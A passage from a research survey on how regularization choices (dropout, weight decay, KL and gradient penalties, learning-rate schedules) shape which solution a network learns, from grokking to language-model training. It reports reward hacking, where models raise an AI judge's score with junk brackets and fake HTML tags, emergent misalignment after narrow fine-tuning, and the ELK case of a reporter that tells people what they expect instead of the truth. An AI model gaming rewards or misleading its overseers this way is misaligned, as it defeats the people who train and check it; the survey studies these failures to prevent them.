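In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) replaced weight decay with dropout in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They applied dropout only to the neurons in the feedforward layer, at rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with three random seeds for each rate. All three networks at 0.2 and all three at 0.5 grokked, though apparently much more slowly than with weight decay. An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, never led to grokking.

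The dropout networks' general method was spread across more frequencies. Each network used eight or nine main frequencies at a dropout rate of 0.2 and five to seven at 0.5, compared with three to five in five networks with the same architecture and weight decay. The usual wave formula explained 71% to 74% of the variation in the logits at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 86% to 89% at 0.5, compared with more than 90% in most of the networks trained with weight decay. Test accuracy was about 99.6% at a dropout rate of 0.2 and above 99.95% at 0.5.

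Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks may have needed more training, and that dropout requires redundancy. The results are therefore consistent with a more redundant version of the same method, but they don't rule out an additional mechanism at the lower rate.

Dropout may also have helped by preventing the rounding errors that can stop learning without weight decay. It lowers the correct logit at some steps, which could keep the computed loss above zero. This effect can't explain Doshi and colleagues' main results, because they used squared error and their networks could generalize without any regularization.

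In two other experiments, dropout mainly changed when the networks generalized. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, added dropout to transformers learning addition modulo 53. At a high enough rate, the networks generalized within 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared. In *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), where networks classified the states of a simple model of magnetism by energy, a dropout rate of 0.04 was enough to speed up generalization. Neither result shows that the networks would have kept memorized answers without dropout. Generalization could also speed up with more dropout and still be slower than with weight decay.

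### Redundant and backup circuits

Redundancy helps because dropout can destroy information at every layer. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) estimate that a network without redundancy retains a fraction (1 − q)ᴺ of its information capacity after N dropout layers, while a suitable redundant code retains 1 − q. With q = 0.1 and ten layers, these fractions are 35% and 90%.

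*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained small networks on three tasks, each of which was to decide whether four bits contained an odd number of ones. It varied the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9 and the width from 16 to 128 hidden units. Dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to 50%, and the drop was sharper in narrow networks. The paper proposes that dropout makes the network encode each feature redundantly across more neurons, which leaves room for fewer features, so the network discards the less essential ones.

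Dropout had the opposite effect in the two-feature model, where it made the model use an additional feature. If a proxy already handles most training examples, a narrow network might drop the core feature to make room for copies of the proxy. This is speculation, because the parity tasks contain no proxy.

*RED* (2021) found more direct signs of redundancy in a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Merging redundant neurons removed more parameters on average when the last layer had dropout, but the results varied widely across the ten runs at each dropout rate.

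Networks can also develop backups without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers in language models and found that other layers partly compensated, even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect compensation for individual attention heads across several model families. In GPT-2 Small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this compensation on one task to two heads that normally suppress copied words. The presence of a backup circuit is therefore not evidence that dropout created it. Measuring dropout's contribution would require comparing models that differ only in dropout rate, which these studies don't do.

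### Tests with misleading features

Few experiments vary dropout and then test whether a network relies on a proxy. One of the clearest is in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). Each example has 50 features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. A single threshold on one feature separates the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternate across seven bands, so a network needs a more complicated rule.

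The researchers trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 units at dropout rates of 0, 0.05 and 0.10. They then shuffled some features across test examples so that those features no longer matched the labels. Shuffling the simple feature reduced a score of how well the network separates the classes from 1.00 to 0.50, the level of guessing, while shuffling all 49 complicated features left it at 1.00. The results were the same at every dropout rate and at two strengths of L2 penalty. The networks could still learn the complicated features when the simple one was absent.

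This shows that a little dropout doesn't overcome a strong preference for a simple feature, but it leaves higher rates untested. It doesn't contradict the linear derivation, because Shah and colleagues rotated the data at random. Each input was therefore a mixture of all 50 features, and dropping one input could not remove the simple feature by itself. Dropout also made no difference in the crescent experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues.

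There is even less evidence from the standard image tests. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) measures worst-group error on Waterbirds and CelebA, but its ResNets used no dropout. *FairDropout* (2025) tests worst-group accuracy on both datasets and on MultiNLI. It uses example-tied dropout, which assigns some units to particular training examples so that memorized information can be switched off later. Because this method controls which units each example uses, the results don't show what a higher rate of ordinary dropout would do.

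## Weight decay, schedules and penalties in language-model training

In the modular addition experiments, a network trains on the same few thousand examples many thousands of times. Large language models usually train on most of their text only about once during pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a huge collection of text. Memorizing a passage then does little to lower the loss on later batches, so there is no fixed set of memorized answers for weight decay to counteract. Weight decay mainly affects how quickly and stably the model learns.

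"Fitting solution" also needs a different meaning here, because text can't be predicted perfectly. If two continuations are equally likely, the lowest possible cross-entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, so no weights can bring it to zero. The closest equivalent to several fitting solutions is several models with the same loss.

### Weight decay in a single pass

GPT-3's developers described weight decay as providing a little regularization. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), using a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Even without weight decay, the model's loss on new text was almost the same as on its training text, so there was hardly any overfitting to prevent. Yet the final training loss was lower with a weight decay coefficient (λ) of 0.1 or 0.3 than with no weight decay.

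They attribute the gain to the higher effective learning rate that comes with smaller weights. Because Adam rescales the gradient, this rate is proportional to η/‖w‖ here, rather than to η/‖w‖² as in plain gradient descent. In a simple linear model, the excess loss after t steps is at most roughly:

(1 − ημ)ᵗ · d² + ησ²

Here d is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, μ is the lowest curvature and σ² measures the gradient noise. With μ = 0.01, a learning rate η of 0.1 leaves 37% of the first term after 1,000 steps and a rate of 0.2 leaves 14%, but the higher rate doubles the noise term. This would explain why the models with weight decay had a higher loss for much of training but a lower loss at the end, when the schedule had reduced both η and the noise term.

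To test the explanation, D'Angelo and colleagues trained models without weight decay but adjusted the learning rate η so that η/‖w‖ matched runs with weight decay. This reproduced the whole loss curve with 32-bit numbers, but the matched runs diverged with bfloat16, a common format with 7 fraction bits instead of 23. In another experiment with longer text sequences and η = 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without weight decay diverged late in training, while weight decay kept training stable. Lowering η to 0.0006 also prevented divergence but slowed learning.

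They conclude that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regularizer. Their evidence is strong for the loss of a small model trained in a single pass, but they did not compare what the matched models had learned. Larger models also seem to retain some of the text they were trained on only once. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, measured the loss of finished models with 1 billion parameters on their training text and on new text. The gap between the two losses shrank steadily as λ increased.

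### Strong weight decay on repeated text

Computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of good text, so developers increasingly repeat their data, and models can again memorize it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens. At the customary λ of 0.1, too many passes over the data or too many parameters raised the loss on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

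They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes over the training data together. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. With these settings, larger models were consistently better.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* found the same tendency in much larger models. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) gives these benchmark scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens in total:

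| Passes over the data | λ = 0.0316 | Twice as strong | Three times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

The paper suggests raising λ in proportion to the square root of the number of passes. For ten passes, this gives about 3.2 times the usual λ, although doubling λ scored higher than tripling it.

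Studies differ on how model size affects the weight decay needed when data repeats. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that small models especially need stronger weight decay, whereas Kim and colleagues found that larger ones did. The results may differ because Kim and colleagues gave every model the same 200 million tokens, so larger models had less text per parameter, while the other study compares models at fixed ratios of tokens to parameters.

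Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, separate the benefit of strong weight decay from its cost. The simplest version of their formula adds a term for overfitting to the loss expected from fresh data:

extra loss = P · R · N/U

R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of different tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 250 million different tokens, N/U is 4, so each repeat adds 4P. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut P by about 70%, so each repeat then added about 1.2 times the original P. But it also raised the loss in single-pass training at every compute budget.

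Strong weight decay therefore helps only when the data is repeated enough. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training models with the size and number of passes that their formula recommended for each λ. With 250 million tokens and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, where lower is better) was 20.3 at λ = 1 and 23.1 at λ = 0.1. With 500 million tokens and the same compute, it was 18.8 at λ = 1 and 18.5 at λ = 0.1. They used the same learning rate for both values of λ, so part of the difference could again come from the effective learning rate.

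These studies make the small-task results about memorization more relevant to language models trained repeatedly on the same data. They provide little evidence about proxies, which also work on new text from the same source.

The best λ also depends on whether the model will be used alone or combined with others. When Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of several models, they got better results by training each model with less weight decay and more passes over the data, even though each one alone overfitted more. These changes lowered the extrapolated loss for an unlimited number of models from 3.34 to 3.27. Kim and colleagues suggest that overfitted models may learn different features of the data, which complement one another.

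### Dropout and masked inputs

Developers have largely stopped using dropout in large-scale pretraining. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained without it had a lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and, after fine-tuning, on question answering. Using dropout only early in training was also worse than using none. Sufficiently large models were easier to edit when trained without dropout. The paper suggests that dropout leads a model to store several copies of a fact, which resembles the redundancy in small networks.

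Dropout can still help when data is scarce. Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) found in *STLM Engineering Report* that it reduced overfitting in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and they saw some signs of a benefit even with plentiful data.

A related method hides random tokens in the input. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next token from both the original text and a masked copy, using 100 million unique tokens and strong weight decay. Masking lowered the loss by about 0.006 in a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 in one with 1.4 billion. Strong, tuned weight decay lowered the loss much more, from 3.88 to 3.42 in a model with 257 million parameters.

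Xu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified theory in which each text contains some details unique to it and some generally useful clues. A model can lower its training loss by recognizing the unique details and recalling what came next. Masking makes those details unreliable, so the model has to rely more on the general clues. In the largest model, masking helped most where a common word or punctuation mark followed an unusual context, such as a rare name or garbled web text. This fits the theory but doesn't establish that the model had previously been recalling specific passages.

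### Equal loss, different abilities

Two language models can have the same pre-training loss and still differ in how well they adapt to other tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial text and models that filled in hidden words rather than predicting the next one. Because they knew the rules that generated the text, they could calculate the lowest achievable loss and train the models until their loss was close to it.

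They produced models of equal loss in three ways. They continued training after the loss had stopped falling, increased the model's size, or added an adversarial objective designed to make its internal features less useful for other tasks. As an extreme case, they also considered a lookup table that represents each sentence only by the correct word probabilities. In the following comparison, they trained a new last layer on two tasks about the grammar behind the text:

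| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst accuracy. Increasing the model's size while loss stayed nearly constant raised accuracy by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the kind of text.

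Liu and colleagues connect these differences to flatness, which they measure by adding up the curvature of the loss in all directions. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a total curvature of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial model had a total curvature of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. As training continued after the loss leveled off, curvature fell and accuracy rose by 1.6 to 4.0 points.

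Their theory explains why training could keep changing a model whose loss is already minimal. Because text is unpredictable, individual batches still produce gradients that move the weights. Near a minimum, this gradient noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, and it slowly moves the weights towards flatter solutions. The number of steps this takes is proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate, so halving the learning rate quadruples the number of steps.

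They also prove a link between flatness and useful features for a model that predicts one hidden bracket in a sentence of matching brackets. The model can count the brackets and fill in whichever type is one short, or it can get the same answers from a large collection of random features. The counting solution is flatter, and its features also work for counting mismatched brackets in other sequences.

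This result bears more directly than most on which solution a language model learns. But the proof about noise concerns plain gradient descent, while the transformers were trained with AdamW. The experiments on flatness show only a correlation, and searching for flat minima in image networks, as described earlier, did not consistently reduce reliance on spurious features.

Han and colleagues have since tested the broader claim that pretraining loss doesn't determine later performance, using natural text and models with up to 4 billion parameters. They varied λ in pretraining and then fine-tuned each model by training it further on a specific task. In one set of models with 1 billion parameters and 140 training tokens per parameter, pretraining loss was 2.609 at λ = 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1. After fine-tuning, the models with λ = 0.3 and λ = 1 performed better on reasoning tasks than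 the model with λ = 0.1, and λ = 0.3 was best.

Among models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, those with λ = 1 performed best after fine-tuning, although a λ of 0.5 or 0.6 gave the lowest pretraining loss at every model size except the largest. Stronger weight decay remained better when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate and several fine-tuning settings. Simple classifiers also predicted sentiment and topic more accurately from the internal representations of models trained with stronger weight decay, which may make these models easier to adapt. Han and colleagues explored three explanations, but flatness was not one of them, so their results support Liu and colleagues' observation about loss but do not test their explanation. Their models also differed in loss, whereas Liu and colleagues held loss nearly constant.

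### Learning-rate schedules and the spread of bad behavior

Fine-tuning data is again small enough for several solutions to fit it. A model trained on risky financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or to give harmful answers generally. The second outcome is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one domain worsens behavior in others.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cited earlier evidence that the general solution is more efficient and stable than the narrow one, and asked whether the learning-rate schedule could lead a model to the narrow solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 schedules. Some lowered the learning rate smoothly, while others repeatedly raised and lowered it. An AI judge scored the models' answers to other questions from 0 (harmful)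 to 100 (harmless).

If a schedule had found a narrower solution, its run should have scored clearly better than another run with the same or higher training loss. The researchers therefore looked for pairs in which the run with the lower training loss also scored better. The table gives the largest difference in score among these pairs.

| Type of question | 24 questions | 100 questions | Full set |
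|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 18.8 points | 8.7 points | 4.1 points (200 questions) |
| Questions about harmful topics | 15.7 points | 4.9 points | 2.1 points (320 questions) |

The apparent advantages mostly disappeared as the number of questions grew, so they were probably sampling noise. Runs that fitted the financial advice more closely also tended to give more harmful answers elsewhere. The schedules seem to have changed how far the model moved towards general misalignment, rather than which solution it approached.

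Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested only one model on one dataset and did not vary weight decay. They trained only with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Many of the schedules had similar training curves, so they may not have differed enough to produce different solutions.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports more favorable results from lowering the learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of performance on the fine-tuning task. In most cases, stopping early avoided misalignment and kept more than 90% of task performance, because the models mastered the task before they became misaligned. Only 2 of the 12 open models consistently became misaligned.

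The two findings are compatible because they are based on different standards. A model can perform a task well long before its training loss stops falling, so a model trained at a lower learning rate might keep its performance simply because it fits the data less closely. Showing that the lower rate leads to a different solution requires comparing models at equal training loss, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues did.

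Differences in the training data can also be mistaken for differences in the solution a model learns. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to reverse the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and the model then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. Comparisons of training settings need the same control, since researchers might otherwise mistake a learned style of answer for a change in the model's goals.

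### A penalty that names a reference behavior

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is usually a proxy for what the developers want. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to raise the score without giving better answers.

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training maximizes:

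average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's own answers, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to an answer. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. A KL penalty pulls the trained model's behavior towards the reference model's and, unlike weight decay, does not depend directly on the size of the weights.

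The choice of reference therefore matters as much as β. *GARDO* (2025), which applies the method to image generators, gives the optimal probabilities under this objective:

π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(reward(x)/β)

As an illustration, suppose that there are only two possible answers, a correct one and an exploit that earns one point more. The optimal model chooses the exploit this often:

| Exploit's probability in the reference | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
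|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% | 96% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

A strong penalty keeps a rare exploit rare, but it can't remove one that the reference model already uses. If the reference gives an exploit and a legitimate answer equal probability, only the proxy reward determines which one training favors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the similar point that the penalty limits how far the model moves, but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees a low rate of exploitation only if the reference rarely exploits the reward and the model stays close to the reference. The same formula applies to good answers, so a penalty that suppresses rare exploits suppresses rare improvements just as much.

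### What KL penalties do in practice

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured both effects on school mathematics problems. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, scoring answers with either a fixed rule that checked the final answer and its format or an AI judge that assessed correctness. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

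| Reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the judge and no KL penalty, the larger model became almost useless at the task. The smaller model's scores from the judge rose sharply while its true accuracy fell, as its answers filled up with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty prevented the larger model's decline. It improved the smaller model by only 3.5 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. With the fixed rule, which is harder to exploit, the smaller model did about 8 points worse with the penalty than without it.

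These results help explain why developers disagree about whether to use the penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training.

The table compares training with and without a penalty, so it doesn't show how exploitation changes with β. Another experiment varied β for a model with 1 billion parameters that summarized online posts. With the best fixed penalty, the model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time, according to a stronger reward model that the researchers treated as the true standard. Periodically replacing the penalty's reference model with the current model raised this to 78.1%. In theory, the optimal model after several resets is the same as with a weaker fixed penalty, but no fixed β they tried did as well, so the path of training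 mattered as well as the objective. In a different model with 1.5 billion parameters, resets made no real difference (82.0%, compared with 82.5%).

The gradient penalty in the table doesn't need a reference model. It subtracts γ‖∇J‖² from the average reward J, where γ is the penalty's strength, and so favors weights that can change slightly with little effect on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits are often found at narrow peaks of the reward, where slightly different answers score much worse. In training with the AI judge, the gradient did grow as reward hacking began.

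The method also improved conversational answers. With a reward model trained on AI preferences, a model with 3 billion parameters won 44.2% of comparisons without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. But an exploit can also lie in a broad region where the reward barely changes with the weights, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could then encourage it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* objects on theoretical grounds that the gradient measures how sensitive the reward is to the weights, not whether the answers are correct.

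### Penalties in supervised fine-tuning

A KL penalty can also be added to supervised fine-tuning, where it penalizes changes in the model's behavior on questions outside the training domain. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that training on narrow data shifted the model's internal representations of unrelated questions in much the same direction as those of the training questions. They suggest that a model generalizes bad behavior when its training data doesn't show where that behavior should stop, and they cite earlier work on KL penalties as consistent with this.

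*BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests a more targeted penalty that discourages changes in selected internal features associated with misalignment. The penalty worked well during a single pass over the fine-tuning data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued for more passes.

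## Choosing training settings to favor intended behavior

A KL penalty can hold a model to good behavior only if developers already have a reference model that behaves well. A more ambitious proposal needs no reference model. If the intended solution scores lower than any proxy on some measure, such as the size of its weights, then penalizing that measure should favor the intended solution. This should hold even where nobody can tell right answers from wrong ones, because the penalty depends on how the network computes an answer, not on whether the answer is correct.

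In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this idea for an AI system that knows more than the people questioning it. For every penalty they consider, they find a possible case in which the penalty would select the wrong solution.

### Two ways to answer the same questions

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. But the forecast would look just as good if a thief had put a fake picture in front of the camera. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the fake picture somewhere in its calculations. Developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads these calculations and answers questions about what is really happening.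 They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

At least two reporters fit this training data. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. Asked whether the diamond is still there, they answer:

| Scene | In the training data | Direct translator | Human simulator |
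|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched | yes | yes | yes |
| Theft visible on camera | yes | no | no |
| Theft behind an obvious fake picture | yes | no | no |
| Theft behind a perfect fake picture | no | no | yes |

Adding scenes of the last kind to the training data wouldn't help, since people would label them "yes" and so train the reporter to simulate people. Labeling mistakes in other scenes also favor the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. The surgical ink gave a proxy the same kind of advantage.

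### Five penalties and where each could fail

Christiano and Xu's group, the Alignment Research Center, looks for training methods that work in the worst case, so a possible failure counts against a method even if it is unlikely. To keep the cases simple, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the person reason with a network of linked variables.

The first penalty is on complexity, for example through weight decay or early stopping. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while an honest reporter only has to find and translate the predictor's representation of each fact. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, and the translation gets more complex as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes 1,000 units to describe. The translation might take 200 units if the predictor represents whole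 objects, but 2,000 if it represents atoms. The same penalty would then select the honest reporter for the first predictor and the human simulator for the second.

A penalty on computation time might do better than one on complexity. The simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the scene to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. This fails if the training questions need only easy reasoning, because the simulator's time is then fixed, while the translator may have to consult a huge number of variables. Christiano and colleagues find this objection less discouraging than the one against complexity penalties, because a clever set of harder questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

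They also consider penalizing reporters that rely on results the predictor computes late. A simulator needs the finished video, whereas a translator can answer once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. But this penalty can fail if a thief first tampers with the camera perfectly and only later decides whether to steal. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be safe is still undecided. A reporter that answers as soon as either fact is settled finishes sooner than a translator, and it will say that the diamond is safe.

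Training could also penalize a model for working with many different predictors. This would favor a translator, which depends on the details of one predictor, over a simulator, which needs only the video. But a simulator could avoid the penalty if it contained a description of its own predictor and gave nonsense answers when attached to any other. That adds little complexity if the predictor is easy to describe, as a model of many atoms that all obey a few laws would be.

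The last penalty is for inconsistent answers. If two scenes are almost identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a simulator's answers will differ suspiciously. However, a reporter could learn to look consistent to human checkers, and the effort this takes may not grow with the size of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this counterargument far from watertight and think some consistency check could still give the translator a large advantage.

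The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *ELK prize results*, describes a similar problem for proposals that test whether a reporter is useful for predicting people. If simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, a simulator with a scrambled model of people can appear useless on these tests and still be simpler and faster than a translator.

These arguments show that none of the penalties is guaranteed to work, but not that they would usually fail. Christiano and colleagues expect the penalties at least to narrow the range of situations in which training favors the simulator. None of this is based on experiments, so we can't use it to estimate how often a real network would learn either reporter.

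### What has to be true

Using a training setting deliberately in this way depends on four conditions. Existing results support some of them and count against others.

1. Training can reach both solutions. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a change of random seed was enough to switch an agent's preference from the color of its target to the shape, so both were within reach.
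2. The intended solution is cheaper under the chosen penalty. This seems to fail on Waterbirds, where a strong L2 penalty sharply lowered ordinary training's worst-group accuracy.
3. The strength of the penalty changes which solution is better, not just how soon it appears. In the ungrokking experiments, networks lost the general method at almost the same dataset size whatever the value of λ.
4. Someone can tell which solution the network has learned. Small tests can mislead, since the apparent advantage of some fine-tuning schedules in the experiments by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues shrank roughly as a power law as the number of test questions grew.

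Whether the third condition holds depends on how well each solution fits the training data. Let L be a solution's training loss and C its cost under the penalty. The total is L + λC, so the intended solution has the lower total when:

λ · (C_proxy − C_intended) > L_intended − L_proxy

The table uses made-up differences of 0.02 in loss and 4 in cost.

| Better fit | Lower cost | When the intended solution has the lower total |
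|---|---|---|
| Equal | Intended | At every λ above zero |
| Equal | Proxy | Never |
| Proxy | Intended | Only when λ is above 0.005 |
| Intended | Proxy | Only when λ is below 0.005 |

Raising λ helps only in the third case. In the vault example, the two reporters fit the data equally well, so which one the network learns depends on which penalty developers choose. The penalty's strength doesn't matter as long as it is above zero and not so strong that the network can't fit the data.

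The inequality also fits the results on small tasks. In the ungrokking experiments, both circuits fitted the training data, so λ made little difference. On Doshi and colleagues' corrupted labels, memorizing fitted better than the general method. With the amount of data and corruption fixed, stronger weight decay lowered the share of memorizing neurons, and enough of it stopped the network from memorizing the corrupted labels. Stronger weight decay also let networks generalize from less data. Waterbirds resembles the last row, because the counterexamples make the background rule fit worse and a strong penalty reduces the effect of that disadvantage.

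### Choosing a setting takes counterexamples

Developers rarely know all the quantities in this inequality, so they try several settings and compare the results. If the test data contains no counterexamples, the intended solution and the proxy score the same. Developers therefore need counterexamples to choose a setting, but they could add any they have to the training data instead.

One could reply that choosing one number takes far less information than training a network. Picking the best of 50 settings extracts at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, from the counterexamples. This is too little to store the labels of even six examples with two possible classes, whereas a network can easily memorize all 56 waterbirds on land. A few counterexamples might therefore be enough to choose a setting, even if a network trained on them would learn nothing that generalizes.

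Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence for this reply in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They compared several training methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or not. For each method and data set, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, including weight decay, learning rate, batch size and when to stop. They chose the best combination either by worst-group accuracy on held-out data, which requires group labels, or by average accuracy, which doesn't. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the four data sets.

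| Training method | Group labels used in training | Settings chosen with group labels | Settings chosen without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Equal sampling of classes | no | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Groups cut to equal size | yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Ordinary training with well-chosen settings beat group DRO with badly chosen ones by about eight percentage points. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares use group information to select the final model, even those designed to train without it.

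The table doesn't isolate weight decay, because all four settings varied together. The benefit of also training with group labels differs between data sets. With well-chosen settings, ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, close to group DRO's 87.1%, but on MultiNLI it reached only 67.6%, compared with group DRO's 78.0%. Cutting the groups to equal size made the result less sensitive to regularization settings, so changing the data can reduce the need to tune them.

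### How few are enough

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that choosing models and settings became unreliable when the held-out data had few counterexamples to the spurious correlation. They kept the correlation as strong in that data as in training, as they expect it to be in fields such as medical imaging, where data is scarce. Earlier evaluations, they note, often had plenty of held-out examples from the smallest groups, so the selection experiments don't show that a handful of counterexamples is enough.

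Suppose that all 50 settings produce networks that rely on the proxy, and that each network gets a given counterexample right 20% of the time by luck. With two held-out counterexamples, a network has a 4% chance of getting both right. If the networks' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 gets a perfect score is 87%. With five counterexamples, that chance falls to 1.6%. A few counterexamples can therefore be enough to reject settings that lead to a proxy. Ranking the better settings takes many more, because even with 60 counterexamples, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about five points.

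Some selection methods need no group labels. In *Change is Hard* (2023), choosing models by their accuracy on the worst class lowered worst-group accuracy by only 2.4% on average compared with oracle selection. This criterion did best among those that need no group labels on 10 of 12 data sets. It probably works because the hardest group often makes up much of one class's errors. But the held-out data still has to contain correctly labeled counterexamples, even if nobody has marked them as such.

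A few counterexamples can also help in training. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses a small reference set to set the weight of each training example. With about 60 reference examples, roughly 1% of the combined training and held-out data, it reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The reference labels have to be reliable, though. With the full reference set, corrupting 30% of the labels lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 82.5%. Deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues' method of retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set, worked about as well when Izmailov and colleagues tested it.

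A modest number of counterexamples can guide the choice of a setting, but on Waterbirds, training on those examples helps at least as much. Using counterexamples only for tuning makes more sense when there are too few to train on without the network memorizing them, or when developers want to keep them out of training so they can still use them as a test.

None of this helps with the vault, where people would label the crucial examples wrongly. Developers could choose a setting on easier problems with known answers and hope that it also favors the intended solution on hard ones. The modular addition results give little reason to expect this to work, since the best λ depended on the architecture, the amount of data and the length of training.

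### Goals in games

The same questions arise for agents that learn from rewards. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

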